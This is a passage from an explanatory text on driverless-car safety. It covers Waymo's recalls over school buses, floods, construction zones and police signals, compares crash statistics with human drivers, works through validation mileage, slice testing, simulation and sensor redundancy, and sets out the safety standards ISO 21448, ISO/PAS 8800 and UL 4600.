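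The rules therefore remove much of the vagueness about what a car should do once it has detected the things around it. The remaining vagueness is in a set of numbers that people can debate, and these are much easier to review than an unstated intention. The rules do little about detection. Weast acknowledges that RSS needs accurate positions and speeds for other road users. He reasons that if everyone behaves within the model's assumptions and nothing else in the car fails, only a sensing failure can lead to a crash.

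## What do the Waymo recalls of 2025 and 2026 show about gaps found after deployment?

A proof that a car obeys its rules doesn't help when two of the rules conflict, and developers may discover the conflict only after the cars are in service. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was operating in 15 American cities by November 2026, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). In the year to that month, it filed at least five safety recalls over how its cars drove. A recall in the United States requires the manufacturer to describe the defect to NHTSA and fix it. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software itself, so it has sometimes fixed the defect before filing the report.

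| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moving off past a school bus whose signals are still active | 3,067 | New software in all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software in all cars by 29 June 2026 |
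| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software in all cars by 6 November 2026 |

The first three counts come from the recall reports. The last two come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, which describes the November filings. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave the June figure, 3,871, for November.

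In each case the car may have lacked a rule for the situation, had two conflicting rules, or failed to perceive something a rule depended on. These causes have different remedies, but the public record doesn't always show which one was responsible.

### Moving off from a stopped school bus

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm, a small stop sign on the side, while children get on or off. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a media report that one of its cars had failed to do so. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a bus near students getting off, and turned left around the bus.

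Waymo explained the problem in the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again while its signals were still active. The software had a feature to keep the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. If the software determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, the car drove on to clear the path.

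The report therefore shows a conflict between two desired behaviours, getting out of the way of a bus that needs to move and waiting for one that is letting children off. The software put the first ahead of the second, and the remedy reversed that order. The report leaves open whether Waymo's engineers had ever ranked the two, or whether the ranking was a side effect of something else in the design.

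The feature already existed, but the trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software began to classify the cars as impeding priority vehicles at school bus stops. The new predictions may have been better on average, and engineers who tested only the predictions could have approved them without checking whether a car stayed stopped for a bus. Perception in the narrow sense seems to have worked, since the cars had at least begun to stop.

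The behaviour also resembles the badly written red-light rule, which a car could satisfy by stopping for a second and then driving through. Waymo's cars stopped, as the Texas law requires, but then drove on before the law allowed them to.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) and then passed the bus. Its engineers identified the cause in October. By the time of the recall, the company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo points out that the sensors and collision avoidance kept working while the cars passed. That reduces the danger, but a child who steps out from in front of the bus may be hidden until the last moment, and waiting protects that child without relying on detection.

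### Incidents after the fix

The software fix did not end the incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 illegal passings of stopped school buses by the time of the recall (Campus Safety Magazine, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, 2026) and 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026). A district spokesperson said the violations had continued after the recall. Austin and Atlanta both asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children travel to and from school.

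On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA states in the query that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which every car had the new software. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

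NHTSA's "majority" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the notice gives no total and the periods before and after the fix differ in length. The fix was completed eight weeks after the first known case, and the query opened almost a year after the fix. If there had been 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the 50 weeks that followed, 60 per cent would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.5 to 0.6. School holidays and changes in fleet size would complicate the comparison further.

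NHTSA also defined the behaviour more broadly than Waymo did. Its information request covers passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm or is finishing unloading. A car with the corrected ranking could still pass a bus in either situation.

So the fix may have resolved the conflict it addressed but left other causes in place. NHTSA has said it wants to identify them, and a separate investigation has already described one.

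### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

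The car stopped as it should, so no top-level rule was missing, and the account includes no conflict with priority vehicles. The immediate cause was a person's wrong answer to the car's question. It is unclear from the account why the car had to ask. The car may have been unable to tell whether the signals were active, which would be a failure of perception, or its designers may have required confirmation every time.

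The question was also badly suited to a yes-or-no answer because it combined two questions. An assistant would answer "No" if they thought the vehicle was not a school bus, or if they recognised the bus but didn't notice the lights. The NTSB has not yet published what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong.

Writing "if in doubt, ask a person" into a specification only moves the judgement to someone else, whose task then needs its own specification. The designers have to decide what the assistant sees, how long the assistant should look before answering, and what the car should do if its sensors contradict the answer. For instance, if the software had detected the stop arms, a "No" from the assistant should not have been enough to let the car proceed.

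A wrong "No" is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children instead of making it wait until the bus moves. It would be reasonable to let the car drive on only when its own sensor data support the assistant's answer or a second assistant confirms it. Some cars would then be stuck for a while beside parked buses. Less than six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the criteria by which the car or a remote assistant decides that the car may proceed.

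People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning, so the incident is poor evidence that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. It does show that a human fallback, in this case the operator in Tempe, can fail at a task that looks simple.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

The freeway recalls are harder to diagnose. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs, so these were failures of perception. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

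On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo's report, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The first explanation is a conflict between rules, like the one at the school buses, and would require a different ranking, while the second is a failure of perception and would require a better detector. Waymo presumably has recordings that would show which explanation applies to each car, but the report doesn't include that breakdown.

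The remedy covered both possibilities. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. Slowing down in this way is a good design because it doesn't depend on a definite detection. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. According to Rivers, the November filing lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, when cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Soon afterwards, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

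California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", Paoletto reports. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that it was working with the state to resume service. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped freeway rides everywhere else. The restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

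In Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo says the closed-lane defect appears in "unusual circumstances". The published accounts don't establish whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or gave them too little priority. Waymo may also have had no rule that covered the patrol cars on Highway 280. Officers who slow traffic by driving across the lanes put out no cones or signs, so a rule about construction zones would not apply to them.

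Events like these also tend to cluster. Five of the Phoenix cars made their mistake on the same day, and all seven Bay Area cars made theirs on another. Cars with the same software are likely to respond to the same cones in the same way, so a gap that one human driver would reveal once can show up across a fleet within hours.

### Quick fixes

The flooding recall is a clearer case of a car detecting a hazard and responding wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, and carried on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) attributes no error to the sensors. The car needed a rule to stop, but the report doesn't specify whether it had none for that kind of road or whether a competing aim, such as not stopping in fast traffic, outweighed it. Waymo responded the same day by keeping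 its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding.

Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, argues that the three recalls, over buses, floods and construction zones, followed one pattern. Each time, Waymo said a fix had dealt with the problem and kept operating, and more incidents followed. He adds that all three recalls came only after prominent news stories, though he accepts that this doesn't prove the stories caused them. He thinks restrictions of this kind are hard to get right because a company can't keep track of every hazard as it arises.

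The autumn events support him more strongly than the evidence he had when he wrote, because they followed a complete software remedy and not just a temporary restriction. He also asks whether fixes have become harder since a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one large network does most of the driving. The recall reports contain nothing that would answer this. In Waymo's favour, its monitoring caught the first school bus case before anyone complained, and Claims Journal reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The recalls are also consistent with the company's claim that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

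His point applies to some restrictions more than others. A ban on freeways is easy to follow, because maps reliably show which roads are freeways. A ban on closed lanes is much harder to follow, because a crew can close a lane that no map shows as closed. The car then has to recognise the closure itself, which it had failed to do before.

### An officer out of sight

The other November recall came after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, the Waymo car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

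Two explanations fit this brief account. The software may have dropped the officer from its world model as soon as they were out of view, much as Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian. Or it may have kept the officer in the model but had no rule for how long an instruction lasts. People assume that "stop" means "stop until I tell you otherwise", even if a lorry passes in between. Developers have to specify that for a machine, along with an exception for an officer who has finished and left. If the order lapses after five seconds, the car could move off too early while a slow lorry is passing, but if it never lapses, the car could block the junction until a remote assistant intervenes. Waymo had updated its cars by 6 November, but the news reports don't describe which rule the update contains.

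### What speed is safe near a school?

A Waymo vehicle hit a student in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day and said the injuries were minor.

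NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". It covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools and whether this one kept to the speed limit. Keeping to the limit doesn't by itself show that a car was cautious enough, because it may still be unable to stop in time. The table uses the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking from the earlier stopping-distance example, for a hypothetical case in which a child runs into the car's path from behind a parked vehicle.

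| Speed | Stopping distance | Impact speed if the child appears 8 m ahead | Impact speed if the child appears 5 m ahead | Time to drive 200 m past a school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | 34 km/h | 40 km/h | 18 s |
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | 14 km/h | 27 km/h | 24 s |
| 20 km/h | 5.0 m | Stops in time | Just stops in time | 36 s |

At these distances, slowing from 40 to 20 km/h prevents what would otherwise be a hard collision with the child, and it delays the car by 18 seconds. That delay seems worthwhile outside a school at drop-off time, even though a child could still appear too close for the car to stop.

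Perception may have failed here, but this is not established. If the SUV hid the child completely, the gap would be in the rule for how fast to drive past double-parked cars when children are nearby. If the child was visible before running behind the SUV, the car might have been able to keep track of the child and slow down. NHTSA's opening document gives neither the car's speed nor the moment the car first detected the child.

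Any rule would also have to define "near a school". A rule that applied only on the street outside the gates might not have covered a collision up to two blocks away. A rule based on what the car can detect, such as a crossing guard or a group of children on the pavement, would work on streets without school signs. But it would again depend on the detector, and it would also slow the car beside playgrounds and bus stops.

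## Can test results and driven miles stand in for a specification?

If a fleet of driverless cars injures far fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance, it may not matter much if engineers never agree on a written rule for what counts as "near a school". Injuries are what people wanted to prevent, and researchers can count them without defining them in terms of pixels or braking pressures. Driving in real traffic also exposes the cars to situations that no engineer thought to list, and it tests the sensors, software and brakes together.

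Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, wants automated cars judged by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" instead of a single incident or viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says that people have expected these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers.

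### Waymo's record

Waymo's latest figures, announced in September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The counts include every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
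|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

A peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles found a similar reduction for pedestrians, 92 per cent, according to Waymo.

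Seven is a small number, but luck can't explain the gap. Even if Waymo's true rate would normally produce 14 pedestrian injury crashes over that distance, that is 85 per cent fewer than the 93 expected from human drivers. The human figure includes an estimate for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number falls to about 63, and the reduction is still 89 per cent.

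The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Only one involved a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate. With so few pedestrian crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 97 per cent fewer than human drivers to 69 per cent more. The independent evidence is strong for crashes in general, but nearly all the evidence on pedestrians comes from Waymo's own, larger count.

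### Is the comparison fair?

Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the human average is too low a bar because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Many human drivers also have older cars with fewer safety features, but this seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

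Another problem is that driverless taxis often run empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of several companies' driverless cars with those of human drivers. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. Among driverless crashes with people on board, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, and having no one in the car does not protect pedestrians. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo had 82 per cent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than expected.

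The comparison also leaves out freeways, so Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes doesn't affect it. The results vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 3 per cent more in Austin, where there was little data. They warn that their findings may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage.

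These criticisms make the size of Waymo's advantage less certain, but it's hard to see how they could remove it. On the streets where it has driven so far, Waymo has very probably injured far fewer people than human drivers would have.

### How far does a car have to drive?

A company that wants this kind of evidence before it launches has to drive a long way. Suppose it wants to show that its cars collide less than once per 3.85 million km. If their true rate were exactly that, the probability of a collision in any one kilometre would be p = 1 ÷ 3,850,000, and the probability of driving n kilometres without one would be

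(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For 95 per cent confidence, a car that only just fails the target should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3 × 3.85 million = 11.5 million km

The factor of three applies to any rare event, and *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) also derives it. The factor assumes that the event never happens during the test. If the cars have one collision, they need to drive 18.3 million km instead.

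Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so the required distances are longer. The figures in the table are based on 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 40 km/h.

| What the test should show | Distance without such an event | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one collision per 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | 4 months |
| Fewer fatal crashes than human drivers in Waymo's cities (one per 73 million km) | 219 million km | 6 years |
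| Fewer deaths than on German roads in 2019 (one per 250 million km) | 749 million km | 21 years |
| A tenth of the German rate | 7.5 billion km | 214 years |

The second row uses the human crash figures that Teoh and colleagues collected. At the rate in those figures, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo could show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower only if it had been in no more than one, counting any in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo car. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

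Testing only the detector doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to establish what was in each picture. Gottschalk and colleagues worked out the cost for a system ten times as safe as German drivers, with half the tolerable risk allotted to perception. Even with one picture for every ten metres, the test needs 1.5 trillion labelled pictures. At five minutes each and the German minimum wage, the labelling would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Automatic labelling has presumably become much cheaper since then, but a labelling program can make the same mistakes as the detector it is supposed to check.

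### What happens after a software update?

These calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. Strictly, miles driven before an update count as evidence for the new version only if the update made nothing worse, which is what the test was meant to find out. An update can make a car less safe, as happened when one caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions. It points out that researchers commonly do this for other safety technology, and that smaller groups would give less certain results. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect, but it is much weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Its pace that spring was about 4 million miles a week, so a version in use for one month would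 cover about 27 million km. This is more than enough for the target of one collision per 3.85 million km, but only an eighth of the distance in the table for fatal crashes.

Engineers can keep some of the evidence by saving the raw sensor data and ground truth from earlier tests and running each new version on them, as BMW's method does. This works well for a detector, since the same pedestrian is in the recording each time, but less well for the planner, because the people in a recording can't react when the new version brakes earlier or takes a different path. Berk et al. (2018) listed the mathematical treatment of system changes among the problems researchers had not fully solved.

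### What an average hides

Suppose a car never detects a person lying in the road, and meets one in its path once every 20 million km on average. It has a 56 per cent chance of finishing the 11.5 million km test without meeting such a person. If it has no other collisions, it also meets the target, since one collision in 20 million km is rarer than one in 3.85 million. But it gives no protection to people lying in the road. If the company expands to a city where people lie in the road 20 times as often, the same car will have a collision every million km on average.

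Waymo's own figures vary a good deal by type of crash. Its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. In the IIHS comparison, the overall crash rate was 68 per cent lower, but the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher. That increase could easily be chance, since there were only three such crashes, and Waymo's later figures suggest that it was. But a reader who knew only the overall rate would have had no reason to check crashes with cyclists separately.

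### Testing by situation

One remedy is to report results separately for each kind of situation. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a method for this called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. A "slice" is a set of test pictures with something risky in common, such as darkness, glare or a pedestrian partly hidden by a vehicle. A language model suggests slices and engineers review them. Each slice gets a higher weight if a miss would be serious, if the situation is common and hard for the detector, and if good average results might make people overconfident. The pictures with the highest total weight go into the test, and the tester reports how well the test covered each slice.

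In a trial with 1,000 street pictures, Hüger selected 200 at random and 200 by weight. A missed pedestrian in a risky situation turned up in 34.0 per cent of the random pictures and 98.5 per cent of the weighted ones.

Most of that increase comes from how misses were counted. A miss counted only if the picture belonged to a slice, and 634 of the 1,000 pictures belonged to none, so a typical random sample could score no more than about 37 per cent. The detector was also very small and found fewer than 5 per cent of the labelled pedestrians in the random set, so almost any picture with people in it would reveal a miss. The trial therefore gives little evidence of how well the method would find the rare mistakes of a good detector. The slices for small, crowded and partly hidden pedestrians also depended on the detector's output, so they excluded any picture in which it detected nobody.

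The rule about reporting coverage in Hüger's method is more valuable than the selection of pictures. The weighted set contained two night pictures and none with glare. Because the tester must report these gaps, which a single detection rate would have hidden, a customer can see that the result is not evidence about driving at night.

Testing by slices also makes the required number of encounters more manageable when there are few slices. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses less than 1 per cent of people in one slice, engineers need 299 unrelated encounters without a miss. Twenty slices need about 6,000. But a detector that copes with rain and with darkness separately may fail on a rainy night, so combinations need testing too. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions would take over 300,000 encounters. Engineers also have to think of the slices, so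 the testing relies on a partial list of situations, much as a specification does.

### When a test result is less certain than it looks

The detection rate in a test can also be wrong because of the test itself. Suppose a detector has to find at least 99 per cent of pedestrians, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a detection rate of 99.5 per cent. With a sample that large, the usual margin of error is only 0.07 percentage points, so the result looks very reliable.

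That margin covers only the luck of the draw. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the test pictures may not represent the streets where the car will drive. If the engineers judge that 99.5 per cent of the labels are reliable and 99 per cent of the data are representative, about 98.5 per cent of the evidence is usable. If the detector has an even chance of being right in the remaining 1.5 per cent, the estimated detection rate is

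0.985 × 99.5 + 0.015 × 50 ≈ 98.76

That is below the target. The estimated miss rate has risen from 0.5 to 1.24 per cent, although nobody has found another missed pedestrian. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would shrink the margin of error to 0.02 points, but it would not reduce the 0.74 points that come from doubts about the data. Careful relabelling or recordings from more places would help more.

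The even chance is a deliberately neutral guess, and the other two figures are judgements too. Label errors can also make a detector look worse than it is, as they did in the Waymo recordings used to check the simple lidar detector. The adjusted figure is a better basis for a decision than 99.5 per cent with a tiny margin of error, but it shouldn't be read as the true detection rate.

### Learning from near misses

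Collisions are too rare to count, so engineers can count near misses and extrapolate from them using extreme value theory. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Suppose that in a million kilometres a fleet passes within 2 metres of a pedestrian 1,000 times, within 1.5 metres 100 times and within 1 metre 10 times. The count falls by a factor of ten with each half-metre. If this pattern continues, the fleet will come within half a metre once per million kilometres and hit someone once per 10 million. Engineers can therefore estimate the collision rate after a tenth of the distance in which they would expect one collision.

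The standard formula for the share of near misses that go a further distance y beyond the threshold is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ (sigma) sets the scale and ξ (xi) determines how quickly extreme cases become rarer. The regular tenfold drop is the special case where ξ approaches zero. With ξ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 metres, the formula predicts about 107 passes within 1.5 metres and 17 within 1 metre, close to the numbers in the example. But it also predicts a collision every million kilometres, ten times as often as the regular tenfold drop would imply. The estimated collision rate therefore depends heavily on a handful of close passes.

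The method also assumes that collisions are a more extreme version of near misses, with the same causes. This is plausible when the car detects everyone and sometimes leaves too little room, but doubtful when it misses someone, because it doesn't try to leave room for a person it hasn't detected. If engineers take the distances from the car's own object list, the data will also omit near misses with people the car never detected. Engineers would need independent recordings to include those cases.

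### Simulation

A simulator can run many cars at once without injuring anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) describes one that generates realistic traffic continuously instead of replaying a fixed set of scenes, so it can estimate a crash rate. In about 6,000 simulated runs, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

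A simulated test like this can quickly and convincingly show that a planner isn't good enough. Proving that a planner is safe enough is harder, because the simulated road users must then behave like real ones, including in the rare situations that cause crashes. The simulator in this test also gave the planner the ground truth, so the estimate is for a car that never fails to detect anyone. To account for missed detections, engineers have to model when the detector fails, which they can only learn from real recordings.

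Waymo used simulation differently. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other one. This is good evidence that the software avoids many deadly human mistakes. But every scenario came from a crash involving human drivers, so the test couldn't reveal a mistake that only a machine would make, such as driving off with a person underneath the car.

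### Three sensors and a vote

The third way to reduce test driving is to test the parts separately and calculate how the whole will perform. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used this approach for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its example is a simplified car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian.

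In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. Zero misses don't prove that a sensor is perfect, so the method adds one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters. The estimated probabilities of a miss are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same person, which has a probability of

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

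or about 1 in 91,000. To support the same estimate by testing the whole car, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure, a hundred times as many encounters. The saving grows as the target gets stricter. For the 1.5 trillion pictures in the German calculation, Gottschalk and colleagues found that two independent detectors would reduce the number to about 52 million.

All of this depends on the sensors missing people independently, as it does in other redundant designs. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, something makes two of the sensors miss a person at the same time. The car would then fail to brake about ten times as often as calculated. The engineers probably wouldn't notice, because there is a 90 per cent chance that none of their 1,000 encounters would be of this kind.

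Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving independence to the necessary precision takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so the saving disappears. They also trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. Even when the two networks had different designs and different training data, the correlation between their errors was about 0.6, where independence would give zero. Errors from cameras and radars should be less correlated, because those sensors differ much more than the networks did. But if two detectors each miss one person in 500, even a correlation of 0.01 makes them both miss the same person six times as often as independent detectors would.

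Werling and colleagues assume independence only in their first example. In their full method, they look for shared influences and model them, such as rain, which shortens the range of the sensors and makes the road slippery. This is sensible and can make the estimate much more realistic, but it covers only the shared causes that someone has thought of.

### A record comes after the driving

Waymo's figures are good evidence for letting its cars continue on the streets where they already drive. They couldn't have justified the first driverless trip, because the cars hadn't driven those miles yet, and they are much weaker evidence for driving in a new city, on a new kind of road or with heavily revised software. Waymo says the comparison doesn't establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides by other means before each release.

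Regulators also have trouble keeping such a record up to date. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and read the remaining descriptions one by one. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them.

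"Injure fewer people than human drivers do" is in a sense a specification, and a fairly precise one, but it applies to a whole fleet over millions of miles. No car can check it while driving, and engineers can't derive from it how long a car should wait behind a school bus. A fleet can meet it even if some of its cars drive past children getting off a school bus.

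## What do standards and regulators accept when no complete specification exists?

When someone has to decide whether a driverless car may carry passengers, the car has no long driving record and no complete specification to check it against. Standards bodies and regulators mostly ask instead for a methodical search for what could go wrong and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

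### Shrinking the dangerous scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Change the design or restrict the car, then test again | Search for them, so that they become known |
| Not hazardous | Check that they stay that way | No action needed |

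The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups. Suppose engineers developing a city taxi describe what it should do and where, then list hazards such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. For each hazard, they look for functional insufficiencies that could cause it and the triggering conditions. They might find that the camera detects fewer people when the sun is low and straight ahead. They can then add a sensor that glare doesn't affect, make the car slow down in strong glare, or keep it parked at that hour. If tests show the change worked, the scenario is no longer hazardous.

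Engineers can't write a test for a scenario they don't know about, so they look for surprises in long drives, randomised simulations and accident reports. The rate of surprises gives a rough idea of how many remain. The statistician I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this from an idea of Alan Turing's. The 'share of events that are the only one of their kind' approximates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. If a fleet has recorded 500 dangerous events, and 15 of them are the only one of their kind, about 3 per cent of future events will be of a kind the fleet has not recorded. This estimate holds only for the streets where the fleet drove and the events it noticed.

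Finally, the developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets an acceptance criterion, such as causing fewer injuries than human drivers, and a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a collision. ISO 21448 leaves these values to the developer. The procedure suits an open street because engineers can start with an incomplete specification and keep improving it. But this could continue indefinitely, and the company that wants to launch the car decides when to stop.

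### Standards for machine learning and for the whole car

Three newer documents fill in parts of this procedure. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, engineers identify the hazards specific to a learned component, define its boundaries, check the quality and coverage of its training and test data, and monitor it in use. Checking the data could reveal, for example, that a set of pedestrian videos contains no umbrellas.

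ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system. It extends ISO 26262 to cars with no driver ready to take over when something fails, and incorporates the principles of ISO 21448. It treats learned components as software that needs its own safety evidence.

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It does not prescribe integrity levels like the A to D scale for brakes, according to the notes *Safety, Verification, Certification, and Formal Methods for AI/ML-Based Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. Instead, the developer has to show that its chosen approach is adequate for the risk.

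Dropping the levels avoids the unsolved problem of applying them to machine learning. In conventional standards, engineers grade a risk and apply the methods that a table lists for that grade. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give two reasons why this doesn't work for machine learning. The standards never stated how effective each software method has to be, so engineers can't show that a new method for neural networks is as good as an old one for ordinary code. Machine learning also can't meet the failure-rate targets. The strictest level in industrial safety allows a function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed, while Adler and Klaes put typical misclassification rates between one in 10 and one in 1,000.

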